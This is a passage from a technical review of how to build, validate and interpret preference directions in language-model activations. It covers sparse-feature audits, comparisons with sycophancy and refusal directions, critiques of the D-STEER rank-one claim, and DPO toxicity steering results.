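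Researchers can start by computing one direction per domain and comparing them by cosine similarity. The right baseline is the cosine similarity between directions computed from two samples of the same domain, since sampling noise alone makes directions differ. Where they had enough data, Joad and colleagues drew additional separate samples of 32 prompts to check stability. If directions from different domains are about as similar as directions from two samples of one domain, there is little reason not to pool the domains.

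**Human or model labels.** Random labelling errors, including random disagreement between human annotators, shorten the average without changing its expected direction. If a quarter of the labels are reversed at random, the true mean shrinks by half and c falls to a quarter of its value. If c falls from 0.20 to 0.05, the number of pairs needed for an expected cosine of 0.95 rises from about 37 to 176. A consistent taste among the annotators, however, changes the direction itself.

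An AI judge may be more consistent and so produce higher agreement from fewer pairs, but its biases are just as consistent. The same is true of data like Olmo 3's, where the label largely reflects which model wrote the answer. For a direction meant to represent human preferences, human labels are safer if there are enough pairs to average out the noise. If only model labels are available, it helps to use several judges and answers from several models, and to check that the direction is similar across them.

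In the worked example, balancing the pairs by length removed length from the average but meant discarding data. Matching isn't always desirable, because some prompts need longer answers and the annotators may have been right to prefer them. Building the direction twice, with and without matching, shows how much the choice matters. If the cosine between the two versions is close to the cosine between directions built from two random halves of the pairs, length contributed little.

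### The prompt and the token position

The prompt should stay in context, with the same chat formatting the model will receive in use. The part of the activation that depends only on the prompt cancels in the subtraction only if both answers follow the same prompt. Without the question, the model also cannot represent whether "three to four days" is a correct answer. The surrounding text matters even when the answers stay the same. Braun built vectors from the same questions in seven formats, and their pairwise cosines ranged from 0.07 to 0.86.

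The activations must come from a token in the answer or after it. A token in the prompt can't attend to the answer, so its activation is the same for the chosen and rejected answers, and the difference is zero. Joad and colleagues could use a position just before the answer because they compared different prompts.

The first answer token works well when the answer is a single letter. In longer answers it mainly reflects how the answer opens, and if both answers begin with the same word, the difference is zero. It can still be useful for a decision the model makes before writing anything, such as whether to refuse.

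The last token's activation can contain information from the whole answer, but it also reflects local details such as whether the text ends in a full stop or halfway through a list. The builder should at least use the same kind of token in every answer, for example the marker that closes the assistant's turn. A shift of a few tokens can make a large difference. Rios-Sialer and colleagues tracked a model's preference for sooner or later rewards across the four tokens between the user's message and the model's reply. The two groups of activations overlapped heavily at the marker that ends the user's turn and were cleanly separate three tokens later.

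Averaging over all answer tokens reduces the influence of any one word, but it also dilutes a property that appears in only one sentence. In *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Mráz and Shenk (2026) averaged because they expected a feature of the whole answer to suit an intervention at every generated token. They present this as a design choice, so their success doesn't show that averaging works better than using the last token.

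The direction did transfer to a different task. They trained it on 400 questions, each with a short-term and a long-term answer, then asked the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to choose between some money now and a larger sum later. Without steering, the later sum had to be 2.67 times as large, on average, for the model to be indifferent. Strong steering towards the short term raised this ratio to 8.34, and strong steering towards the long term lowered it to 1.12.

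For free-form answers, a reasonable default is to average activations over the answer's tokens if the vector will be added at every generated token, and to keep a last-token version for comparison. If the two vectors differ greatly, it is worth testing both.

### The layer

The layer where a probe performs best can be a poor layer for steering. In the temporal-preference study by Rios-Sialer and colleagues, the probe performed best at layer 26, but steering worked best at layers 19 to 22. Adding the vector at layer 22 with a coefficient of 50 multiplied the odds of the long-term option relative to the short-term one by about 3.4. The effect dropped from layer 23 onwards and was weak at layer 26.

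One plausible explanation is that the vector has to be added before the components that use it. Rios-Sialer and colleagues swapped activations between prompts to find which parts of the model affect the choice, and the attention block at layer 24 was among the most important. A change at layer 26 can't affect that block, even though a probe can still read the result there. However, according to their methods summary, they built the steering vector at the best probing layer and then injected it at others. The sweep therefore shows where that vector works, and vectors built separately at each layer might give a different pattern.

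Mráz and Shenk built a separate direction at each layer they tested and found that steering worked best at a later layer than probing, so the best steering layer is not always below the probe's peak. Their averaged direction was most accurate at layer 24 on questions with explicit time words (96.0%) and at layer 32 on questions without them (77.0%). Steering changed the model's choices most at layer 44 of 64, although layers 24 to 48 all had some effect.

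Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, found an even larger gap between probe accuracy and steering effect in Gemma 2 2B. A trained probe exceeded 93% accuracy at every layer, but steering at early layers had no effect. A probe can use any direction that separates the examples, whereas steering changes the output only if later layers carry the added vector through to the relevant tokens. Billa therefore applied the model's final output step directly to the intermediate activations and counted how often the correct next token ranked first. Steering at the layer with the highest count gave at least 99.7% of the best effect found by a full search in four of five task families, but only 0.1% in the fifth, geography.

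This shortcut doesn't transfer easily to preference data, because a preferred answer has no single correct next token. Its measure of success also probably favours late layers, since raising the probability of one word is easiest near the output. For a broad preference, a direct test is more trustworthy. Joad and colleagues used held-out prompts to choose layer 20 for Gemma 2 9B, 16 for Llama 3 8B and 14 for Qwen 7B. To remove the direction in Llama, they used layer 12 instead.

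If the direction will only score answers, the layer to use is the one where it is most accurate on held-out pairs. If it will steer, it is worth trying every second or fourth layer through the middle and later parts of the model, and judging the generated text as well as the probabilities of prepared answers.

### The length of the vector

The simplest option is to average the raw difference vectors, which gives pairs with longer vectors more influence. Scaling every vector to length 1 before averaging gives each pair equal influence. Either way, the average is shorter when the vectors point in different directions, so steering with a coefficient of 1 changes the activations less for some datasets than for others.

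For steering, it's clearer to scale the final vector to length 1 and express the coefficient as a share of the average activation length at that layer. Mráz and Shenk report average lengths of 202 at layer 24 and 355 at layer 48, so their largest coefficient, 128, was 63% of the average at layer 24 but 36% at layer 48. Raw coefficients can't be compared across models either. Joad and colleagues used unit-length directions with a coefficient of 100 for Gemma and 2.5 for Llama.

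Steering too strongly damages the text. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that a coefficient of 50 worked best and that output quality declined at 60. A random vector of the same length is a useful control, because any sufficiently large disturbance changes a model's answers. Mráz and Shenk used random vectors perpendicular to their direction and found smaller shifts that didn't consistently follow the sign of the coefficient. The vector's length doesn't matter when ranking answers with a single direction, because doubling it doubles every score.

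### The procedure

1. Decide whether the direction is for steering or scoring, and set aside separate prompts for choosing the settings and for the final test.
2. Collect at least 200 pairs per domain, recording the source of each answer and label and the length of each answer.
3. Run the model on both answers after the same prompt, with the usual chat formatting. Save the last-token activation and the average over the answer at a range of layers.
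4. Compute c, the cosine between the averages of two random halves, and the share of differences that point away from the average of the others. Add pairs if the halves disagree, and split the data by type of prompt if many differences point the wrong way.
5. Compare directions across domains, label sources and length-matched subsets. Pool the data only where the directions are about as similar as two random halves.
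6. Average the differences and scale the result to length 1.
7. For scoring, choose the layer and token position by accuracy on held-out pairs. For steering, test several layers with coefficients from about 5% of the average activation length upwards, in both directions, alongside a random vector of the same length.
8. Fix the settings and run the final test once on the unused prompts, reporting the share of prompts that moved the wrong way as well as the average effect.

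## Finding out what the direction encodes

A direction can be the same when computed from either half of the data and still mix length, tone, accuracy and anything else that differs between chosen and rejected answers. One way to separate these properties is to express the direction in terms of sparse features, which people can then try to name. Wedgwood, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) did this in *DSPA* for a steering method that suppresses selected features while the model generates text. They concluded that discourse and style dominate preference directions.

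### The DSPA feature audit

Wedgwood and colleagues took their preference data from UltraFeedback, a set of about 61,000 prompts whose answers an AI model had rated. They ran Gemma 2 9B over the answers and measured, at a late layer, the share of tokens on which each sparse feature was active. They subtracted the rejected answer's share from the chosen answer's. For example, a feature active on 6% of the tokens in the chosen answer and 15% in the rejected one has a difference of −9 percentage points.

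The steering method breaks these differences down by the features active in the prompt. The audit sums the breakdown over those features, which gives an average over all pairs with extra weight on prompts where many features are unusually active. The result is close to a chosen-minus-rejected direction written in sparse features, except that it records how often each feature is active, not how strongly.

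They examined the 50 features that leaned most towards rejected answers, the 50 that leaned most towards chosen ones, and 50 random features for comparison. A language model, gpt-5-mini, described each feature in a sentence or two from passages where the feature was strongly active. In a separate step, the same model assigned each feature to a category using only the description.

| Category | More active in rejected answers | More active in chosen answers | Random features |
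|---|---|---|---|
| Discourse | 34 | 28 | 15 |
| Grammatical words | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| Content | 5 | 7 | 18 |
| Structure | 1 | 5 | 6 |

Discourse means language that manages the conversation, such as polite openings, hedges and changes of topic. Discourse features make up 68% and 56% of the two preference groups, compared with 30% of the random group. With 50 features in each group, differences this large are unlikely to be chance. Content features are correspondingly rare. Only one feature across the two preference groups directly concerns safety. It is labelled as being about illegal or clearly harmful activities, and it had the second-strongest lean towards rejected answers.

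Polite phrases that frame what follows are more common in rejected answers, while polite openings that introduce a request are more common in chosen ones. Openings that lead into an explanation appear in both groups. The counts from this audit therefore don't show which style the raters liked, or whether preferred answers are more or less polite.

### How much the labels and counts can bear

Wedgwood and colleagues describe the labels as approximate, because no human systematically checked them. They instructed gpt-5-mini to look for overall trends and tolerate some counterexamples, which favours broad descriptions. They also started with six categories, but later merged "intent" into discourse and "safety" into content because both had few members. As a result, the discourse count includes features related to requests for step-by-step instructions, which have as much to do with what the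 user wants as with style.

The one safety feature shows how fragile a label can be. The audit used an autoencoder that the team had fine-tuned on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences. In the original autoencoder, the feature with the same index number was described as hedging or clarification that expresses uncertainty. Fine-tuning may have changed the feature itself, so both descriptions could be right. Either way, an audit with the original autoencoder might have found no safety feature.

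The comparison with random features also has a weakness, because averaging over prompts favors features that can be active on any topic, such as one for polite openings, over features tied to one topic, such as cooking. Suppose the share of tokens on which a cooking feature is active is 20 percentage points higher in chosen answers than in rejected ones, but only for one prompt in 200. Its average difference is 0.1 points. A discourse feature with a difference of 1 point on every prompt has an average ten times as high. Wedgwood and colleagues say that averaging over many prompts should bring out common, reusable signals. Random features that were equally active overall would make a fairer baseline, and the excess of discourse features might then be smaller.

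They did check that the audit covered the features the method uses. On the first-turn questions of MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions whose answers an AI judge grades, every feature the method suppressed was among the 50 that lean towards rejected answers. This check doesn't show that the audit's descriptions of those features are correct.

The claim that discourse and style largely account for the method's gains remains untested, because no experiment removed a whole class of features, such as all the discourse features. The closest evidence comes from suppressing single features and scoring the answers on eight style scales. Suppressing the feature for polite opening phrases made answers slightly wordier, more structured and more diplomatic, though one would have expected less diplomatic answers from the feature's label. The paper reports the five features with the largest effects,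 and suppressing any of them moved answers slightly towards diplomacy and caveats. A proper test could compare the method's gains using only the discourse features with its gains using only an equal number of other features.

### Is it just length?

Wedgwood and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that a preference direction works simply by making a model write longer answers, which AI judges tend to like. On AlpacaEval, another test with an AI judge, their Gemma models wrote slightly shorter answers with steering than without. Steering also raised the 9-billion-parameter model's MT-Bench scores in subjects where extra words should help less: from 1.95 to 2.35 in mathematics, from 3.33 to 3.55 in coding and from 6.55 to 7.17 in science and engineering.

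In the 2-billion-parameter model, scores rose from 4.05 to 6.60 for roleplay and from 4.17 to 6.05 for writing, but fell for coding, science and information extraction. These gains look much more like an effect of style, though not necessarily of length. Wedgwood and colleagues acknowledge that their checks can't replace human evaluation or judging that controls for length and style.

All this evidence concerns text that the steered models wrote. The audit was very unlikely to find length in the preference data, because it measured each feature's share of the tokens, which doesn't automatically rise with the length of an answer. A direction made from ordinary activations isn't normalized this way and could encode length, particularly if it is read at the last token, where the model may represent how much it has already written.

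### What the preference labels carry

The answers in a dataset limit what any direction built from it can contain. In HH-RLHF, *Preference learning in shades of gray* found very small average differences between chosen and rejected answers on every simple measure it used. Chosen answers had a mean length of 956 characters and rejected ones 940, with medians of 739 and 716. These lengths may include the earlier conversation, but both versions share it, so the 16-character gap between the means would be the same either way. The correlation with being chosen was 0.017 for positive sentiment and −0.007 for politeness markers. Refusal rates were also nearly equal, at 72% to 73%, but rates that high suggest the detector counted many answers that weren't refusals.

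Annotators may have responded to these properties even though the averages are equal. The study's best reward model scored 0.74 at telling chosen answers from rejected ones using the text alone, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding length as a separate input raised the score to 0.77, and adding a refusal indicator raised it to 0.76. The right choice may depend on the prompt. If annotators favoured refusals of dangerous requests and disliked refusals of harmless ones, the two preferences could cancel in an average, while a model that also reads the prompt could use both. Because the averages are equal, a chosen-minus-rejected direction built from HH-RLHF should contain little length or politeness, even if both affected individual choices.

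Clinical data look different. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26,804 choices by more than 736 clinicians between answers from 13 language models. The clinicians also scored answers from −2 to +2 on criteria such as accuracy and harmlessness. Winning answers tended to be longer. For 5,168 of the comparisons, the study tested how well different groups of ratings predicted the winner, using a pseudo-R² that is 0 when the ratings don't improve prediction and approaches 1 when prediction is nearly perfect. Length, clarity and completeness together gave 0.588, slightly more than the 0.551 from accuracy and harmlessness. Refusals and advice to seek further care barely predicted the winner.

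They also describe preference as negatively associated with safety, but their results are mixed. Among shorter answers, the rank correlation between a model's preference score and its safety ratings was 0.62 for accuracy and 0.25 for harmlessness. Among longer answers, the correlations were 0.01 and −0.14. Clinicians chose an answer they had rated worse on harmlessness in only 4.0% of votes, and worse on accuracy in 2.1%. The chosen answer was no better on harmlessness in 46% of votes, and no better on accuracy in 39%. The models also answered different mixes of questions, so comparisons between them are rough. On this evidence, clinical preference is a weak guide to which model is safer, but it doesn't consistently favour unsafe answers.

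Studies of sparse features vary in the same way. *SparseRM* (2025) looked for features that distinguish preferred answers on TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. It links four of the top ten to judging whether a statement is correct, including one for untrue remarks and one for negation or disagreement. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) reports that features for ethical considerations and for mathematical or programming analysis are associated with human preference, but its case studies don't show how common these features are. Ferrao and colleagues' 2025 steering method relied mainly on features for structural presentation, which are scarce in the DSPA audit.

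These studies used different models, layers and data, so they don't isolate the effect of the dataset. Still, a direction built from true and false answers has much more opportunity to pick up correctness than one built from pairs that differ mainly in phrasing. The UltraFeedback results therefore don't justify the general conclusion that preference directions encode style. Wedgwood and colleagues rebuilt their feature map with 1,000 pairs from PRISM and again with 1,000 from Chatbot Arena, and both maps steered about as well as the original. They didn't repeat the audit on these maps, so it isn't known whether discourse features dominate them too.

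### Can style carry quality?

Some of what the audit counts as discourse is part of a good answer. Asking what the user meant is helpful when the question is ambiguous, and a hedge is accurate when the evidence is uncertain. Style can also be a sign of quality without being part of it, if writers who explain things clearly also tend to get them right.

The clinical study contains evidence for this, although it emphasises the gap between preference and safety. The pseudo-R² was 0.588 for a model with only the surface ratings, 0.551 for one with only the safety ratings, and 0.731 for one with both. Adding the safety ratings to the surface ones therefore improved the fit by only about 0.14, and adding the surface ratings to the safety ones improved it by 0.18. Either group of ratings could explain the remaining 0.41 or so. Clear, complete answers were usually also the ones that clinicians considered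 accurate and harmless. Some of this overlap may be a halo effect, since the same clinician gave all the ratings and a good overall impression could have raised every one.

Preferences can also capture quality that a list of criteria misses. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model complete 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, which they produced by varying the prompt. Practising lawyers then judged the results by comparing pairs and by scoring each one against a detailed checklist. The rankings from pairwise choices had an average rank correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, compared with 0.150 for the checklist scores. Single choices matched the intended order only 67% of the time, so the accuracy came from combining many of them. However, the prompts may have changed the polish of the work as well as its substance, and the lawyers could have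 been responding to either.

The "only style" reading is thus too strong, but the reply to it supports using a direction for scoring better than using it for steering. A stylistic signal is useful for scoring as long as clear writing and sound content go together in the answers being scored. Steering can break that connection, because adding a direction that mostly encodes confident, well-organised phrasing may make a wrong answer more confident and better organised.

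### Comparing the direction with named ones

A builder who has directions for refusal, honesty or sycophancy can compute their cosines with the chosen-minus-rejected direction at the same layer. A non-exhaustive search found no published cosines with refusal or honesty directions. In the closest work, Yang and colleagues checked that their sycophancy direction could steer the models, then projected training data onto it. In two of the three model families, preference datasets scored about as high on average as supervised fine-tuning datasets, which contain example answers and are used before preference training.

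A high projection only suggests that a dataset strengthens sycophancy. Benchmarks are a more direct test of what a model has learned. On three benchmarks, SmolLM3's preference stage lowered sycophancy from 53.4% to 48.0% on one and from 76.6% to 74.2% on another, and left it at 91.8% on the third.

The result of a projection depends on the attribute direction and the layer. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) built separate directions for agreeing with a user who is wrong, agreeing with one who is right, and flattering the user. In early layers, the two agreement directions had a cosine of about 0.99, so a projection there would measure agreement whether or not the user was right. In the middle layers, the cosine fell below 0.2. The flattery direction was nearly perpendicular to both in all layers, so a projection onto the direction for sycophantic agreement would miss flattery almost entirely.

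When named directions aren't perpendicular, their cosines with the preference direction have to be untangled. Suppose that a unit-length preference direction has a cosine of 0.30 with sycophancy and 0.40 with friendliness, and that those two have a cosine of 0.6 with each other. The separate weights a and b satisfy

a + 0.6b = 0.30

0.6a + b = 0.40

The solution is a = 0.09 for sycophancy and b = 0.34 for friendliness. Most of the apparent sycophancy was friendliness. Together, the two attributes account for 0.30 × 0.09 + 0.40 × 0.34, or about 17% of the direction's squared length. The other 83% is sampling noise and untested attributes, so a builder should report that share along with the cosines.

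Small cosines need a baseline. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) reports cosines of −0.18 and −0.28 between a persona direction and refusal in two models, and compares them with random vectors, whose cosines stayed within 0.05 of zero. Random vectors are a sensible minimum, but activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so directions built from them can have sizeable cosines even when the concepts are unrelated. A stricter baseline is to rebuild the directions from the same activations with shuffled labels.

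### Shuffling, matching and swapping the data

To shuffle the labels, we flip a coin for each pair and swap chosen and rejected if it comes up heads. We then average the differences as before, and repeat the procedure perhaps 1,000 times. With 100 unit-length differences, the shuffled averages will have a typical length of 1/√100, or 0.1. The 100-pair example in the previous section had an average of length 0.244, well above that. If the real average is no longer than most of the shuffled ones, there is no evidence of a consistent difference between chosen and rejected answers at that layer, so there is little point in interpreting the direction.

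The shuffled directions also show how large a cosine can arise by chance. If 4% of the squared norm of a typical per-pair difference lies along the length direction, the shuffled averages will typically have cosines of about 0.2 with that direction, positive or negative, because the square root of 0.04 is 0.2. A random vector in 4,096 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.016. A cosine of 0.15 for the real direction would therefore be unremarkable, even though it is far larger than a random vector would typically give.

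Shuffling the labels can't distinguish length from quality, because it breaks the label's link to both. The previous section's comparison of directions built with and without length matching can help separate them. Matching leaves fewer pairs, which by itself lowers the cosine with the original direction, so the fairest baseline is a direction built from a random subset of the same size. If the matched direction is much further from the original than this baseline is, length or something that varies with length was a substantial part of the original.

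Regression does a similar job without discarding pairs. For each pair, let ΔL be the chosen answer's length minus the rejected one's, and fit

d = v₀ + b ΔL + noise

where d is the per-pair difference and v₀ and b are vectors. The intercept v₀ estimates the average difference between answers of equal length. It equals the original direction minus b times the average ΔL, so in data like HH-RLHF, where that average is about three words, the correction should be small. In the clinical data it could be large. It could also remove something worth keeping, because a complete answer to a clinical question may need more words.

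Comparing directions from different datasets shows how much of the direction is specific to one group of raters or one source of answers. Noise lowers the cosine between any two estimated directions, but the split-half cosines can be used to correct for this. Suppose the directions from two halves of one dataset have a cosine of 0.8, those from two halves of another have a cosine of 0.7, and the directions from one half of each dataset have a cosine of 0.5. The corrected cosine between the datasets is 0.5 / √(0.8 × 0.7), or 0.67. A value near 1 would mean that the two datasets give nearly the same direction. That could be because both groups of raters rewarded good answers, or because both rewarded the same surface habits.

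To separate those explanations, the builder can write four answers to each of a few hundred new questions: correct and plain, correct and polished, wrong and plain, wrong and polished. Each answer's score is the dot product of its activation with the direction. If polish adds 2 points on average and correctness adds 0.5, the direction mostly encodes style and will usually rank a polished wrong answer above a plain correct one. If the figures are reversed, it encodes something closer to correctness, whatever its sparse features are called. The answers need to be similar in length, and someone has to check that polishing them hasn't changed any facts.

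## What preference training does to activations

A chosen-minus-rejected direction comes from a single model, which need not have had any preference training. Other research compares a model's activations before and after such training. Two papers from late 2025 claim that the change is simple. One describes it as close to a single vector added to every activation, and the other places it in a few directions in the middle layers. If they are right, steering could replace much of preference training while using less compute.

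### Three vectors

"Preference vector" can mean any of three things.

1. **The chosen-minus-rejected direction** compares one model's activations on two answers.
2. **The training shift** compares two models on the same text. It is the trained model's activation minus that of the model it was trained from.
3. **The token-embedding difference** involves no text. A language model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of its final hidden state with a fixed vector for that token, called the output embedding. Subtracting the rejected token's embedding from the chosen token's gives the vector.

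The chosen-minus-rejected direction and the training shift can point in quite different directions. Suppose a model's activations on chosen and rejected answers are (3, 1) and (1, 1) before training, and (3, 4) and (1, 4) after. The chosen-minus-rejected direction is (2, 0) both before and after, but training shifts the activations on both kinds of answer by (0, 3), which is perpendicular to it. A real training shift might instead lie along the chosen-minus-rejected direction. Measuring the cosine between the two would show whether it does, but neither paper reports it.

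### The D-STEER argument

Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *D-STEER*, argue that DPO nudges activations along one direction and leaves the model's beliefs alone. They start with the probability of a single next token. If h is the final hidden state and e_y the output embedding of token y, then

log π(y) = h · e_y − log Z

where Z is the normaliser, the sum of exp(h · e) over the whole vocabulary. Two candidate tokens scored from the same h have the same Z, so it cancels when one log-probability is subtracted from the other:

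log π(chosen) − log π(rejected) = h · v, where v = e_chosen − e_rejected

The gradient of the DPO loss with respect to h is then

∇L = −β [1 − σ(m)] v

where m is the margin inside the loss. Only the size of the gradient depends on the prompt. Its direction is always −v, so reducing the loss means pushing h along v.

To test this, they trained LLaMA-2-7B with DPO on two preference datasets, OASST1 and Anthropic's HH, with β = 1. For each held-out prompt, they subtracted the original model's final-layer hidden state from the trained model's, then averaged these training shifts. The cosines between individual shifts and the average are in the "high-0.9" range according to the text, but peak between 0.92 and 0.96 according to the histogram's caption.

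Raina and colleagues also ran a singular value decomposition on the shifts. This finds the perpendicular directions that account for most of the shifts' squared length and gives each direction a singular value, which measures how large the shifts are along it. The second singular value was typically less than a tenth of the first, and the gap was clearest in layers 22 to 30 of the model's 32. They conclude that the change is "effectively rank-one", meaning that nearly all of it lies along one direction.

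Adding a preference vector, computed as the difference between two token embeddings, to the original model raised its alignment scores up to a moderate strength, beyond which the answers drifted off topic. The paper also reports that reversing the average training shift largely restored the earlier behaviour. That shift comes from comparing two models over many prompts, whereas the embedding difference depends only on the choice of two tokens, yet the paper treats the two vectors as the same and sets them equal in its conclusion.

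### Where the derivation stops

The algebra is correct for two candidate tokens after the same text. For whole answers, it is exact only at the position where the two answers first differ. *MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) uses the result as a starting point for its steering method and points out the result's limits.

An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. The terms before the first differing token are identical for both answers, so they cancel in the difference. At the first differing token, both options are scored from the same h, so the normaliser cancels too. After that, the contexts differ, and each answer has its own hidden states and normalisers. Increasing a token's probability at these later positions means moving h towards that token's embedding and away from the average token embedding, weighted by the model's predicted probabilities, so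 there is no longer a single fixed v.

In the rice example, suppose the chosen answer starts "Three to four days" and the rejected one "It'll be fine for weeks". The vector v is then the embedding of "Three" minus that of "It", which has nothing to do with food safety. The next pair will usually have a different v. Jafari and colleagues note that the identity doesn't imply a common direction when the token pairs vary. Raina and colleagues accept that the combined update is low-rank only if these vectors cluster around a few behaviours. Such clustering is plausible for safety data, where many chosen answers open with "I can't" and many rejected ones with "Sure", but less so for general advice.

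There is also a gap between the gradient and the training shift. Training changes weights, not hidden states. For a small step on prompt x with learning rate η, the hidden state on another prompt x′ moves by roughly

Δh(x′) ≈ η β [1 − σ(m)] K v

where the matrix K depends on how the same weights affect the states on both prompts. The shift points along v only if K happens to map v to a multiple of itself, and K changes from one pair of prompts to the next.

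Two of the paper's observations follow from its setup. Raina and colleagues found that the gradients at a grid of points around a hidden state were essentially parallel, but the formula guarantees this when the two tokens are fixed. They also say that DPO doesn't reorganise token embeddings, but they froze the embeddings during training.

The derivation covers only one position per answer, the point where the two answers diverge, but two papers suggest that this position may carry much of the training signal. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues that early tokens receive stronger gradients in supervised training, RLHF and DPO because they influence every later prediction. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) has a similar theorem, which states that, under its assumptions, supervised training and DPO mainly change the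 first few tokens of an answer and leave later predictions close to the original model's. Both papers call alignment "shallow", meaning that it affects few token positions. Raina and colleagues use the word to mean that it affects few directions, mostly in late layers, and a model could be shallow in one sense without being shallow in the other.

### What a high cosine shows

A cosine of 0.98 sounds as if almost nothing depends on the prompt. But suppose every training shift is the sum of a shared offset of length 5 and a prompt-specific part of length 1, perpendicular to the offset and different for each prompt. The cosine between any one shift and the shared offset is

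5 / √(5² + 1²) = 0.98

At the cosines in the histogram's peak, the prompt-specific part is larger, at 0.29 to 0.43 times the length of the shared part, and accounts for 8% to 15% of the shift's squared length.

The singular values are compatible with a large constant offset plus a complicated response to each prompt. With a cosine of 0.94 and shifts of equal length, 88% of the squared length lies along the average and 12% elsewhere. If the second singular value is less than a tenth of the first, its direction holds less than 0.9% of the total, so the remaining 12% must be spread over at least 14 directions. Raina and colleagues also didn't subtract the average shift before the decomposition, so a large average would appear as a dominant first direction whatever else the shifts contain. Subtracting it first would show how simple the rest is.

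Whether the small, prompt-specific part matters depends on what the training was meant to do. A constant offset to the final hidden state changes each token's score by the same amount on every prompt (ignoring the normalisation step that many models apply just before scoring). Suppose the offset raises "I can't" by 4 relative to "Sure". On a dangerous request where "I can't" was behind by 3, it now leads by 1. On a request for a soup recipe where it was behind by 12, it is still behind by 8. The model now refuses the first request and not the second, but only because the gap between the two replies already differed before training. If the gap had been the same on both requests, the prompt-specific part would have to make the model treat them differently.

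Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined that part directly in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse harmful requests, once with supervised fine-tuning and once with DPO. At each layer, they fitted a matrix and a constant offset to predict the trained model's activation from the original's. They then decomposed the matrix minus the identity, leaving out the constant offset, which would dominate in the D-STEER analysis.

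For both training methods, a few directions accounted for most of the effect, and many others each contributed a little. With supervised training, the number of directions needed to reach a given share of the effect peaked around layer 20 and fell to one at the last layer. With DPO, that number was still rising at the last layer, where Raina and colleagues report a shift close to rank one. The two DPO results can both be true if the final-layer shift combines a large constant with a part that varies with the prompt.

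Pan and colleagues also compared their directions with a refusal direction built in the usual way, from contrasting examples, and found cosine similarities close to zero. Their directions describe which features of the original activation the change from training depends on, not where it moves the activation, so this doesn't directly compare a training shift with an attribute direction. It does show that studying the training and studying contrasting examples can produce different directions for the same behaviour.

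### The missing controls

The D-STEER experiment has no comparison run, so it can't show that the shared offset has anything to do with preferences. Any fine-tuning on conversations might produce one, for instance by making the model expect an assistant's reply. Several additional training runs would help:

- **Shuffled labels.** If a model trained on these gives the same cosines, the cosines are not evidence about preference learning.
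- **Chosen answers alone.** Supervised training on these would show how much of the offset comes from learning to write that kind of text.
- **Another random seed and another preference dataset.** These would show whether the offset is stable and whether it depends on what the annotators preferred.

Pan and colleagues' supervised training run partly fills the second gap, using safety data. It also produced a concentrated change, so such changes aren't unique to training on preference pairs.

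Training on chosen answers alone also matters because DPO can lower the probability of both answers. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with starting probabilities of 0.4 for the chosen answer and 0.1 for the rejected one. Suppose training lowers these to 0.2 and 0.001. With β = 1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.02, even though the chosen answer is now half as likely. The total probability of all other answers rises from 0.5 to about 0.8. A training shift from such a run would mostly reflect movement away from rejected answers, possibly towards text that no annotator saw.

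### How much of the effect one direction recovers

Adding a constant vector to the model before preference training, and measuring how much of the training's effect it reproduces, is a more demanding test than computing a cosine. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) trained four models with DPO on 24,576 pairs that contrast toxic and non-toxic text. Separately, they subtracted a trained toxicity probe's direction from the final layer of each original model, at a strength chosen to preserve text quality. The table gives average toxicity scores on 1,199 prompts designed to provoke toxic text. The last column divides the drop from steering by the drop from DPO.

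| Model | Original | Steered | DPO | Share of DPO's drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.310 | 0.210 | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.335 | 0.241 | 63% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.260 | 0.245 | 94% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.350 | 0.191 | 50% |

In all four models, a single direction thus achieves at least half of DPO's reduction in toxicity, but not all of it. Toxicity is also a favourable case because it is a single named attribute and the training pairs were made to differ in it. The direction came from a probe, not from the average training shift, which might have worked better or worse.

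The same study tested an earlier explanation of how the weights produce this change, which was that DPO turns down a few neurons that write toxic content into the residual stream. Yang and colleagues gave the 256 most toxicity-aligned neurons their post-DPO activations, but this reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect. Nearly all neurons had changed slightly. Between 52% and 58% now contributed less to toxicity and the rest contributed more, with a small net reduction in most layers. So a change that looks simple in the residual stream can come from adjustments throughout the network.

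Steering can recover more of the effect if it uses more than one vector. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) studied image and video generators and argues that constant shifts recover most of the reward gained through reinforcement learning, but it fits separate vectors for each block of the network and for different stages of generation, rather than one global direction. For language models, *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) trained small adapters that modify the output of each block. It reports that they worked well for instruction tuning on Llama 3.1 8B and for reinforcement learning on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with little difference between linear and nonlinear versions. Even a linear adapter adds a different vector for each input, so these results are stronger evidence for editing activations in general than for using a fixed direction.

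### Swapping activations between two models

Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, used activation patching to test which layers carry the effect of preference training. The experiment used the base and Instruct versions of Llama-3.2-1B and 80 preference pairs from Anthropic's data. The Instruct model runs on a text, and its activations at one layer replace the base model's activations at that layer. The rest of the base model then runs as usual. The experiment measures how much this replacement changes the log-probability of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one.

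The effect was concentrated in the middle of the 16 layers and peaked near layer 8. Chaudhury also patched in activations from the tuned model's runs on the chosen and rejected answers. Activations from the chosen answer favoured that answer, as did the difference between the two sets, while activations from the rejected answer favoured the rejected one. This may have little to do with preference training. Activations recorded while a model reads an answer contain information about that answer's words, so inserting them could make those words more likely in any model. Patching in the base model's own activations on the chosen answer would test this. One reported control used random noise, and the other replaced the base model's activations with themselves, which shouldn't change anything.

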